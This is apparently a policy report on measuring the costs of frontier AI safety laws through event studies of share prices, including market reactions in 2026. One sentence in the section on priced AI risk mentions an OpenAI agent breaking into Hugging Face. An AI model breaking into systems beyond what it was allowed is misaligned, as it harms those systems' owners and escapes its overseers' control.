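A transparency law is unlikely to stop developers from releasing model weights, since they can publish both a safety plan and the weights, but a rule that made them pay for harm others caused with modified versions of their models easily could. Venture investors would therefore do better to focus on liability and approval rules than to fight laws like SB 53.

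Investors also have something to lose if there are no rules. Anthropic's warning about an accident at another company applies to start-ups as well. If a fund owns shares in 50 AI companies, all of them could lose customers after one disaster at a frontier developer, and Congress might then pass a hurried law with no threshold.

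## Can share prices show what a law would cost?

Anthropic warned investors about AI laws in its prospectus but didn't estimate what any of them would cost. Share prices could in principle supply the estimate. If investors expect a law to cost a company money, they pay less for its shares when they learn the law is more likely to pass. The drop in the company's total market value reflects how much damage they expect. Economists look for such drops with a method called an event study. It works well for large, sudden shocks that hit many listed companies at once. It is much less reliable for frontier safety laws, which move slowly and bind only a few companies.

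### How an event study works

A company's shares may fall on the day a governor signs a law only because the whole market fell. An event study therefore estimates what the share would normally have done in that day's market and treats the rest of the movement as the possible effect of the news. The rest is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share return − (alpha + beta × market return)

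Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from about a year of earlier trading. The manual *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which applies the method to American fines on banks, uses the period from 261 to 2 trading days before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of firms that newly qualified for stock indexes, ends its period 30 days before the event. An earlier end makes leaked news less likely to distort the estimate of normal behavior.

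Suppose a share has an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.5. On the day the governor signs the law, the market falls 2% and the share falls 4%. The share's expected return was 0.05% − 3%, or −2.95%, so its abnormal return was −1.05%. The law can therefore explain only about a quarter of the 4% loss.

Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to understand it. They then divide the total by how far the share's return typically strays from its expected return over that many days. By convention, the result is statistically significant if this test statistic is above about 2 or below about −2, because chance alone would produce such a value only about 5% of the time.

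If this share's usual daily spread is 2%, its abnormal return of −1.05% gives a statistic of about −0.5, which is within the normal range for a day. The spread grows with the square root of the number of days, so over five days it would be about 4.5%. A longer window is more likely to include the whole reaction, but its larger spread makes a small reaction harder to detect.

### Why a real cost is easy to miss

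Investors react to a change in a law's chances of passing, so a vote whose result everybody expected may not move the share price. Suppose a law would cut a company's value by 5%, and investors think it has a 40% chance of passing. The share price should already be about 2% lower because of the law. If a committee vote raises the chance to 60%, the price should fall by about 1% more.

If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a 1% fall gives a test statistic of only 0.5. Researchers would get a significant result about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for a law that cost nothing. Finding no significant reaction is therefore very weak evidence that a law is cheap.

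Even a clear fall in the share price is not enough to work out a law's cost, because the size of the fall also depends on how much more likely the law became. A 1% fall could mean that a law costing 5% of the company's value became 20 percentage points more likely to pass, or that a law costing 10% became 10 points more likely. To turn the fall into a cost, researchers need a separate estimate of how much the law's chances changed, perhaps from a prediction market.

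Studying more companies helps if their shares move independently. With 16 independent companies, the spread of the average return falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the statistic reaches 2. But AI shares tend to rise and fall together, and averaging can't remove the movements they share. If the correlation between each pair of shares is 0.5, the spread of the average stays above about 1.4%, however many companies the researchers add.

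The table shows how the expected statistic depends on the companies in the study. Each row assumes that the news lowers the value of affected companies by 1% and that each share has a daily spread of 2%.

| Companies studied | Correlation between shares | Spread of the result | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected company | – | 2% | 0.5 |
| 16 affected companies | 0 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| 16 affected companies | 0.5 | 1.46% | 0.7 |
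| Any number of affected companies | 0.5 | At least 1.41% | At most 0.7 |
| 16 affected companies compared with 16 unaffected ones | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| 2 affected companies compared with 16 unaffected ones | 0.5 | 1.06% | 0.9 |

Comparing affected companies with unaffected ones solves much of the correlation problem, because the movements they share cancel out. Most studies of AI regulation do this. But the comparison measures only the difference between the groups. If a law hurts both equally, the comparison shows no effect, and if it helps the supposedly unaffected group, the affected companies look worse off than they are.

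The comparison also needs a reasonable number of affected companies, but frontier safety laws affect very few. Until SpaceX, the owner of xAI, went public in June 2026, only two of the five best-known frontier developers, Google and Meta, belonged to listed companies.

Researchers can also add up a share's reactions on every date that changed a bill's chances of passing. If a law would cut a company's value by 5%, and its chances go from zero to certain over ten dates, the reactions should add up to 5%. For a single company, the spread over ten days is 6.3%, so the statistic is still only 0.8. Comparing 16 affected companies with 16 others would raise it to about 3.2.

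*US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* uses this approach to study an EU law that requires companies to report on sustainability. Affected American companies had significantly negative abnormal returns around the key events leading to the law's passage. The study attributes these falls to investors demanding a higher return for holding riskier shares. A fall in share price can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as the expected cost of complying, which are hard to separate.

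Share prices clearly reflect some policy shocks. *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations* (Beyer, Tong and Zhou, 2026) examines the tariffs that President Trump announced on April 2, 2025. Shares fell most at the companies most exposed to trade with the United States. Shares in companies that were especially sensitive to uncertainty also fell sharply, then rebounded strongly after the government announced a pause. The tariffs were a large cost for many listed companies, and researchers could measure each company's exposure from its trade figures. These features made the effect on share prices easier to detect, and few if any frontier safety laws share any of them.

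### Leaks, rival news and unlisted companies

Investors often learn about a policy before its official announcement. Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati (2025), in *Weapons and wealth*, found that European defense shares rose strongly around the announcement of the EU's Readiness 2030 defense plan, especially beforehand. A study that measured returns only from the announcement day would have missed much of the gain.

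AI laws are particularly prone to this problem because legislators publish drafts, hold hearings and negotiate for months. Clifford Chance's *The European Commission's AI Regulation* (2021) called the EU's proposed AI Act "long-awaited" when the Commission published it on April 21, 2021. Investors could already have guessed much of its content, so any share price reaction that week would reflect only the surprises.

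Other AI news can also arrive in the same window. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that companies whose shares move closely with AI stocks earned higher returns than companies whose shares do not, and that the gap was larger around the dates when Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI released major models. If Google released a strong model in the same week that a governor signed a safety law, researchers using an event study could easily attribute the model's effect to the law. They can exclude weeks with major releases, but that would leave few weeks to study in 2026.

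Trading volume is a poor substitute for price changes in measuring how investors expect news to affect a company. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines how investors reacted to AI news early that year. Around February 24, prices fell most sharply for service companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly, but trading volume rose almost as much for the comparison companies as for the service companies. Investors may trade a share heavily because they disagree about the news, or because AI is getting a lot of attention.

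The main problem with using share prices to study frontier safety laws is that most of the affected companies were not publicly traded when the laws passed. OpenAI is still private. Anthropic listed in November 2026, after California, New York and Illinois had enacted their laws. Its shares will not have a full year of trading history until late 2027, so any study before then of how they react to the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act will have to estimate their normal movements from a few months of data.

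Listed companies that train frontier models also have many other businesses. If frontier models account for a tenth of Alphabet's value and a law cuts the value of that business by 5%, Alphabet's shares should fall by only 0.5%, even if the law comes as a complete surprise. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so their share prices would also reflect part of any fall in its value, but that effect would be even harder to see.

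### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The most striking estimate of how an AI restriction can affect share prices comes from Italy. OpenAI cut off users there on March 31, 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and restored the service on April 28. The ban suits an event study unusually well because it came almost without warning and was unrelated to how Italian companies were performing.

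Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do. Buying shares in highly exposed industries, such as information and professional services, and betting against shares in less exposed ones lost 1.50% in the first three days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and 5.48% over the whole ban. They then matched Italian companies with European ones of similar size and profitability in the same industries, to account for Europe-wide changes in those industries. By this measure, the exposed Italian companies fell behind by about 9% during the ban.

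They also checked whether exposed companies were simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy, and found no similar effect when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt in August 2022. Measuring exposure by how often executives and analysts mentioned AI on earnings calls gave a similar gap of 8.7%. These checks make it more likely that the ban caused at least some of the losses.

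However, 9% is far too large to be the cost of losing ChatGPT for four weeks. If a company's shares are worth 20 years of its profits, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.4%. A 9% loss would equal nearly two years of profit, and no company lost close to that much because its staff could not use a chatbot in April 2023. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years. Bertomeu and colleagues favor this kind of explanation because exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after the service returned.

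The estimate may also include the effect of other news. A share that typically strays 2% from its expected return in a day will typically stray about 9% over 20 trading days. Averaging across many companies reduces that noise, but the exposed companies were all in one country and mostly in related industries, so many other things could have moved their shares together that month.

The researchers found no significant effect of the ban on the total value of the Italian stock market, so the 9% figure does not mean that Italian companies as a whole lost value. They suggest that large established companies may have gained because the ban held back smaller private rivals. Among listed companies, smaller and newer ones lost the most. This supports the venture investors' worry about restrictions on AI models, although these companies used ChatGPT and did not develop frontier models.

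*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the research, published in an accounting journal. It is mainly about how the ban affected financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9% gap. Analysts in Italy published fewer and less accurate forecasts than they would have without the ban, and the difference between the buying and selling prices of shares grew. Shares that are expensive to trade are usually worth less to investors, so this may explain part of the fall in price.

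Italy's ban was a privacy measure, but it is the closest test so far of a power to block a model. It suggests that blocking a model could hurt its customers as well as its developer. The losses would probably be smaller now because customers could switch to another company's model, whereas Google's Bard, an obvious alternative to ChatGPT at the time, did not become available in the EU until July 2023. A rule that blocked every model above some level of capability would be more like Italy's ban, since customers would have no equivalent model to switch to.

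### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 is the closest thing to a frontier safety rule that anyone has studied using share prices. It covered many subjects, from civil rights to immigration, and one part required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government.

Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, sorted American companies into five groups by how often AI terms came up on their earnings calls. Over the ten trading days after the order, shares in the group with the most mentions lagged those in the group with the fewest by 1.84%, with a test statistic of −2.49. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest fifth of companies. Shen concludes that regulation mainly threatens large companies that already use AI heavily.

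Shen also tested three other events. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the most exposed companies gained 1.49% more than the least exposed, with a statistic of 2.72. The gaps after Trump's 2016 and Biden's 2020 presidential election victories were −0.75% and −0.27%, and neither was significant. These elections are a useful check because neither was mainly about AI. The results suggest that the two groups don't drift 1.84% apart every time there is political news, but two elections are too few to show how often such gaps happen by chance. Running the same comparison on hundreds of ordinary ten-day periods would give a much better estimate.

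The biggest weakness of Shen's result is its window, which covers the ten trading days after October 30 but leaves out October 30, when investors first learned what was in the order. If investors reacted quickly, the study missed most of the reaction. The window also included an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and OpenAI's first developer conference, where the company announced a better and cheaper model. Either event could explain part of the price gap.

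The measure of exposure also doesn't pick out AI developers. The industry with the highest average exposure was educational services, perhaps because the list of AI terms includes single words from phrases such as "machine learning." Insurance agents and local passenger transport also ranked near the top. A duty to share the results of safety tests on frontier models did not make these companies' shares fall. The largest companies, which drove much of the gap, include some that train such models. A study of the order's frontier rules would need to look at those companies separately, and its sample would then be as small as in every other test of a frontier law.

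### The EU AI Act and local laws

Investors do not always treat AI regulation as bad news for every company. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examines share prices when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster growth in AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement. The paper suggests that investors valued experience with EU rules because it would help a company cope with new ones. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk uses of AI and for those with earlier compliance experience.

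This result partly supports the capture argument, since a complicated law can give experienced companies an advantage over newcomers. But differences in size and lobbying did not explain the effect, so the result is not evidence that the biggest companies gained or that lobbying secured the advantage. Companies that were well established in the EU and expanding in AI also earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there, which fits the idea that they gained an advantage over those competitors.

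A company can also outperform others while losing value because of the law. Suppose the proposal lowered the value of companies with little experience in the EU by 2% and that of experienced companies by 1%. The experienced companies would have outperformed by one percentage point despite losing value.

The result provides little evidence about frontier models, because the 2021 proposal did not yet contain the duties for general-purpose models. Investors could learn about those duties gradually during the later negotiations, so there is no single day on which to measure their effect.

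Some research on American rules is similarly favorable. Gies College of Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025) describes work on state and local AI laws by the accounting professors William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, who found that shareholders viewed laws against the misuse of AI favorably and that the laws reduced companies' risk. Companies responded by hiring executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance, which made fines less likely.

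That mechanism could apply to frontier safety laws too, but it could take many years to learn whether those laws reduce risk, because the disasters they aim to prevent are rare. A company can face complaints about a biased hiring tool every week.

In a second paper, the same researchers found that AI laws reduced innovation, largely because the rules were inconsistent and uncertain. This gives some support to companies that want uniform rules, but it doesn't show that those rules should be weak. Shareholders could like a law that reduces innovation if it protects the profits of established companies. *European Union's AI Act* (Gutierrez, Rykaczewski and Vulcheva, 2026) examines whether the EU's law likewise reduces innovation while protecting the public.

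### Do investors demand a higher return for AI risk?

Investors may also respond to AI policy over months and years, too slowly for an event study to detect. If some shares do badly whenever AI policy becomes more uncertain, investors may hold them only if they earn more on average, in which case economists say the risk is "priced."

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) used newspaper articles to test whether U.S. share prices reflect AI risks. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, and used software to sort their vocabulary into 18 recurring topics. Shen kept the 14 topics that contained enough discussion of harm from AI, and compared the words in each with the definitions of the seven AI risk categories in an MIT database. The topics matched four categories: privacy and security, misinformation,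 malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

For each category, Shen measured how far each day's coverage was above or below what recent coverage would predict. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with these surprises and checked whether the most sensitive shares earned more in the following month.

Only misinformation gave consistent results. After adjusting for standard risks, such as the movement of the whole market, the shares most sensitive to misinformation news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, or about 6% to 7% a year. A second method gave a positive and significant result in all 30 versions Shen tried, and the result also held for the years before ChatGPT.

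Other results were weaker. Before the adjustment for standard risks, the difference was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. Of the 75 adjusted estimates from Shen's other versions of the comparison, 24 were significant, most of them only by a looser standard than usual. The shares' sensitivity to the news also changed a lot from month to month, and the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen formed them. Much of the measured sensitivity was therefore probably noise, which makes it harder to believe that investors were demanding payment for it.

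The label "misinformation" is also misleading, because the category came from a single topic about elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and companies' voluntary safety commitments. After seeing these peaks, Shen took rising coverage as a sign that AI policy was becoming clearer. On this reading, the shares most sensitive to coverage do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes more uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

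That interpretation is plausible, but Shen's measure tracks how much the newspaper wrote about AI policy, not whether the news made the rules clearer. Articles about a governor signing a safety bill, a governor vetoing it, or a new proposal would all raise the measure, even though a new proposal usually makes future rules less certain. Before the tests, Shen predicted that misinformation was the category most likely to matter across the market, but did not predict whether the most sensitive shares would earn more or less. Testing the interpretation would require classifying each article in advance as making policy more or less certain, then checking whether share prices responded differently to the two groups.

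The MIT database has a category for AI system safety, failures and limitations, which is closest to the subject of frontier safety laws. None of Shen's topics matched it, so Shen had no measure of it to test. This does not mean that investors ignore catastrophic risk. The newspaper covered the subject, and one of the articles Shen checked was about a leading researcher's fear of human extinction. There was probably too little of this coverage, or too much overlap with other subjects, for the software to separate it. The articles also end in December 2025, before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.

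Kris Shen's paper also looked for a long-term effect. Among large companies, shares of those that talked most about AI on their earnings calls returned 0.96% a month more than shares of those that talked least about it, between 2009 and 2023. Shen attributes this to investors demanding compensation for the risk of regulation. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* offers a simpler explanation for similar gains: AI advanced faster than investors expected. That would raise the shares of AI companies whether or not anyone worried about regulation. Most of Shen's long-term results became insignificant under a stricter method that allows for other sources of risk, although Shen's paper notes that 14 years of data may be too few for that method.

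### Could anyone measure the cost of a frontier safety law?

Nobody seems to have published an event study of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 1047 would be the most promising to study because its outcome was in doubt for weeks before Newsom's veto (Linklaters, *A delicate balance*), so the veto should have surprised some investors. But Newsom issued it on a Sunday (Crowell & Moring, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, 2024), so the first prices to reflect it also reflected other news from that weekend.

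A study of SB 1047 would also have to treat the bill's progress and its veto separately. The bill's chances of becoming law rose from zero as it passed each vote, then fell back to zero when it was vetoed. If investors thought it costly, Meta's and Alphabet's shares should have fallen a little as the bill advanced and recovered after the veto. Adding up the price changes on all these dates would give a total of about zero, however much the bill would have cost.

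The direct costs of transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too small to detect in share prices. Suppose that safety plans, incident reports and an annual audit cost a developer $10 million a year for 20 years. The total, $200 million, would be about 0.013% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. A 2% daily spread in returns is 150 times as large. Even if such a law came as a complete surprise and affected every frontier developer at once, its direct costs would not show up in their share prices. If the shares fell sharply after such a law passed, investors must have been worried about something else, such as stricter laws to follow.

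A law that delays models would cost more. If it delayed all of a developer's profits by three months, and investors required a return of 10% a year, the developer's value would fall by about 2.4%. News that raised the law's chances by 20 points should then lower the share price by roughly 0.5%, still much too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Researchers would have a realistic chance of detecting the cost only if investors expected far larger losses, for example from a ban on a company's best-selling model or liability for a catastrophe.

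Some standard techniques would make detection even harder. *The Price of Permission* limits the influence of extreme returns by pulling the top and bottom 1% back toward the rest. This makes sense in a sample of hundreds of companies, where an extreme return is often due to chance. In a study of a frontier law, however, the extreme returns might belong to Meta and Alphabet, the companies the law covers.

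A company's share price also leaves out most of the law's benefit, because shareholders would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Investors can therefore rationally sell a developer's shares because of a law that would save the public far more than it costs the company. Legislators could use a measured fall of 5% to help compare two ways of achieving the same level of safety, but not to judge whether that level was worth the cost.

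## How did AI shares move when safety politics moved?

Governor Newsom's decisions on California's AI safety bills should have moved share prices too little to detect. Investors could first trade on his veto of SB 1047 on Monday, September 30, 2024. If they thought the bill would cost Meta 1% of its value and had a 50% chance of being signed, the veto should have raised Meta's shares by only 0.5%, which is within an ordinary day's movement. SB 53, which he signed on Monday, September 29, 2025, should have moved prices even less, because it was cheaper to comply with and his signature probably surprised few investors.

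AI shares moved much more on three days in the fall of 2026: September 14, the first trading day after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown; November 5, two days after the midterm elections; and November 30, when Amodei published his second essay. The table compares each day's closing prices with the previous close. Figures marked "morning" are from about 11:30 a.m. in New York, and a dash means no figure.

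| | September 14 | November 5 | November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% | −5.5% | +1.45% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | About −12% | +2.7% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% | −9.3% | +1.4% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% (morning) | −2.2% | More than +7% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% (morning) | −3.6% | – |
| Meta | +1.4% (morning) | −3.9% | – |
| Amazon | −1.6% (morning) | −2.2% | – |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | −10.7% | – | – |
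| Anthropic | Not yet listed | Not yet listed | +15.9% |

### September 14: a call to slow down

Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday, and Altman and Musk agreed with him before markets reopened. On Monday the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chip makers fell much further, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index down 5.9% to its lowest close in more than a month, as RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) reported. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) put Nvidia's loss at 3.3%.

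Assuming that Nvidia's beta is 1.7, its alpha is close to zero and its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, its expected return was about −0.95% when the Nasdaq fell 0.56%. Its abnormal return was therefore about −2.35%, which gives a test statistic of about −1.2. This is not significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large on about one trading day in four.

This calculation understates Nvidia's fall relative to the market, because Nvidia is a large part of the Nasdaq. If it makes up a tenth of the index, its loss accounted for 0.33 of the 0.56 percentage points the index fell, and the other companies fell by only about 0.26% on average. Measured against those companies, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.9% and the test statistic was about −1.4, which is still not significant.

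After the call for an AI slowdown, chip shares fell 5.9% while the Dow Jones U.S. Software Index rose 3.3%. Investors had sold software shares earlier in the year because they expected AI products to take those companies' customers, and a slowdown would give the companies more time to adapt. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, was up 5.6% by 10 a.m., according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). The gap of 9.2 percentage points between chip and software shares would be very unusual even if that gap usually varied by 3 points a day. Investors who had bought chip makers and bet against software companies may have closed both bets at once for some unrelated reason, but the timing makes the call for a slowdown the most likely trigger.

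### Who sells AI equipment and who pays for it

Most companies that buy AI equipment did better that day than those that sell it. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia was down more than 3% late that morning, while Alphabet was up almost 2%. Microsoft and Meta had also gained. The S&P 500's communication services sector closed up 2.79%. Alphabet and Meta are the largest companies in that sector, so their gains probably grew during the afternoon.

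Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the sellers of AI infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. Hyperscalers could stop adding data centers and keep earning money from the ones they had. Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion in cash a year and spends $90 billion of it on data centers. If it cut that spending to $60 billion, it would have $40 billion left instead of $10 billion, and its suppliers would lose $30 billion in sales. Luria compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, which greatly increased its cash flow.

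Amazon's shares don't fit Luria's explanation very well, since they fell 1.6% that morning. Its stake in Anthropic might explain the fall, but Google has a stake too, and Alphabet's shares rose. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. Meta would gain under either theory, but Ives assumed that only the leaders would slow down, while Luria described what would happen if the whole industry did. Luria also doubted that anyone was slowing down, because no developer had announced a moratorium on training.

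The losses were mainly at companies that frontier safety bills would not regulate. GE Vernova, which makes equipment for generating electricity, was down 8% at 10 a.m. Among companies that train frontier models, SpaceX, which owns xAI, was down 1.7%, half as much as Nvidia, while Alphabet and Meta gained. The fall in "AI stocks" is therefore weak evidence that investors feared for the companies the legislation would cover.

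### Other causes of the September sell-off

Oil prices and interest rates were also pushing shares down. Brent crude passed $109 a barrel after Saudi Arabia closed an important pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. RTTNews attributes the broad market's movements largely to oil. The Nasdaq fell as much as 1.3% early in the day, then recovered more than half of that loss as oil prices eased.

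Chip shares did not recover with it. The Philadelphia index was down 5.1% in early trading, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026), and closed down 5.9%. Ten-year bond yields also ended the day slightly lower. Oil and interest rates therefore explain little of the chip makers' losses, although high borrowing costs may have made investors quicker to sell companies whose customers borrow heavily to build data centers.

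Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of OpenAI's main investors, fell more than those of any chip maker. They were down as much as 13.2% in Tokyo before closing down 10.7%. That weekend Altman had endorsed a slowdown and said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which could delay a large payout to early investors. Investors had probably expected some of that delay, because OpenAI was reportedly already leaning toward 2027 in June. This suggests that the talk of a slowdown caused more of the fall, but the two effects can't be separated using share prices because both pieces of news reached investors over the same weekend.

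Some investors thought the warnings had nothing to do with safety. Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, called them "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth". A shareholder who agreed with him would have sold AI shares because of weak demand, even if no safety measures followed.

### Why the September fall doesn't measure a law

Amodei and Altman were asking companies to slow down, and no frontier safety bill advanced in Congress that weekend. On Sunday, before trading began, Trump had played down the need for his administration to rein in AI. He later called the danger "a hoax", according to The News International. Investors had little reason to expect him to sign a strict law.

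Even if a safety law would cut Nvidia's value by 20%, which is a generous assumption, investors would have to have decided over one weekend that the law was almost 12 percentage points more likely to account for all of Nvidia's abnormal return of −2.35%. That seems far too large a shift, given the president's remarks. Voluntary cuts in spending and doubts about demand explain the fall more easily.

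The Nasdaq's loss did not last long either. The index closed at a record on September 21, helped by cheaper oil and lower bond yields, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). A week later it stood at 26,820, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026), which was almost 2% above its level before the essay. Investors may have concluded that developers would not slow down, and Deutsche Bank had thought a slowdown unlikely from the start. Or they may still have expected some slowdown but paid more for shares because of the better news about oil and interest rates.

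### November 5: the midterms and data centers

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, which made safety legislation more likely. The Nasdaq rose 1.44% on November 4, when investors learned the results, although AI shares should have fallen that day if investors feared the legislation. The index fell 5.5% on November 5, its worst day since April 2025, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*.

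The one-day delay makes it less likely that the election caused the crash, but doesn't rule it out. A Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) mentions a tech sell-off on November 4 too, which the hyperscalers avoided. Some investors in AI suppliers may therefore have reacted to the results at once, even as the wider index rose. Others may have needed time to work out which officials had won in the states where companies were building data centers.

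The main political worry was opposition to data center construction rather than to dangerous models. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management expected opposition from people worried about their power grid and water supply. Financial Express also mentions fear of stricter rules for AI companies, but the sources give no estimate of what those rules might cost.

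Investors were also worried about debt. Neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI computing, were already finding it harder to raise money because of higher interest rates. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record that day, and its shares were down 12% during trading. Borrowing makes a company's shares much more sensitive to bad news. If a company has $10 billion of data centers and $8 billion of debt, its shares are worth about $2 billion. A 10% fall in the value of the data centers would halve that.

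Qualcomm's shares also fell more than 9% after the chip maker gave a disappointing forecast, which would have hurt chip shares whoever had won the election. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) named doubts about AI profits, high interest rates and possible restrictions under Democrats as reasons for the month's market swings.

The abnormal-return formula works especially badly here. With a beta of 1.7, Nvidia's expected fall was 9.35% on a day when the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. It actually fell 9.3%, losing more than $440 billion in market value, so its abnormal return was about zero.

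The news may still have hurt Nvidia. AI companies make up so much of the Nasdaq that bad news for all of them lowers the whole index, and the formula counts that fall as ordinary market movement. Measured against the S&P 500, which fell about 4.4%, Nvidia's abnormal return would be about −1.8% with the same beta, though its true beta against that index would be different. An index that excludes AI companies could give a better estimate of the real effect.

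The hyperscalers again did better than their suppliers, but this time their shares fell too. Alphabet and Amazon each lost 2.2%, against roughly 12% for the chip index. Meta and Alphabet both fell less than the Nasdaq, which fits a fear of fewer data centers better than a fear of safety duties for developers. But share prices alone aren't enough to distinguish a fear of fewer data centers from a fear of limits on training new models, because such limits could produce a similar pattern by reducing chip sales while saving the hyperscalers money.

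### November 30: Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published his second essay. In it, he asked Congress for binding rules and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

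Amodei published the essay before the market opened. Lotz's article was first time-stamped 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before trading began. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), were up 8.5% at 11:30 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom*), and closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

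Investors usually react to widely reported news within minutes, so the essay is a better explanation for the 7% gain at the open than for the later rise. About half of the day's gain came after 11:30, more than two hours after the essay was published.

Index funds probably account for some of the later buying. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of that day's close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The many funds that copy MSCI's indexes have to buy a new member whatever they think of it, and they often buy near the close to match the index's price. But other traders had known the date for more than a week and could have bought earlier to sell to the funds.

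AI shares in general were also recovering. Alphabet gained more than 7% that day and CoreWeave almost 9%, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Anthropic had risen 10.98% in the previous session, on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Its shares had climbed from a low of $73.85 on November 25 to $91.88 before Amodei published anything. They reached a record $122.18 on December 3, the sixth session of a rally, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

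Rumors may also have played a part. Over the weekend, AI industry insiders had been discussing reports that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan noted that some experts thought the claims were overblown, but Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. Investors could have taken the rumor as a sign of a very capable model or as a reason to expect government restrictions.

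It is almost impossible to say how unusual the 15.9% gain was. With a beta of 1.7, Anthropic's expected return was about 2.5%, leaving an abnormal return of about 13.4%. The test statistic would be 6.7 if the share's daily standard deviation were 2%, but only 1.7 if it were 8%. Six earlier sessions are far too few to estimate the standard deviation, but an 11% gain in the last of them suggests that it was large.

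The delay was also already public. Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month to make its weights harder to steal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported this on November 19, the day Anthropic went public. The essay added that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not ready by January.

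*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, noted the earlier disclosure and the MSCI purchases but still concluded that investors had not seen the six-week delay as a cost. The rise on November 30 doesn't show this, because investors who had read the prospectus could already have allowed for most of the cost in the price they paid. Anthropic had no public share price when it disclosed the delay on October 26, so there was no immediate reaction to measure.

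The gain also doesn't show that shareholders welcomed Amodei's request for regulators who could block models. One executive's essay changes the chances of a law only slightly, so even shareholders who opposed the idea had little reason to sell that day.

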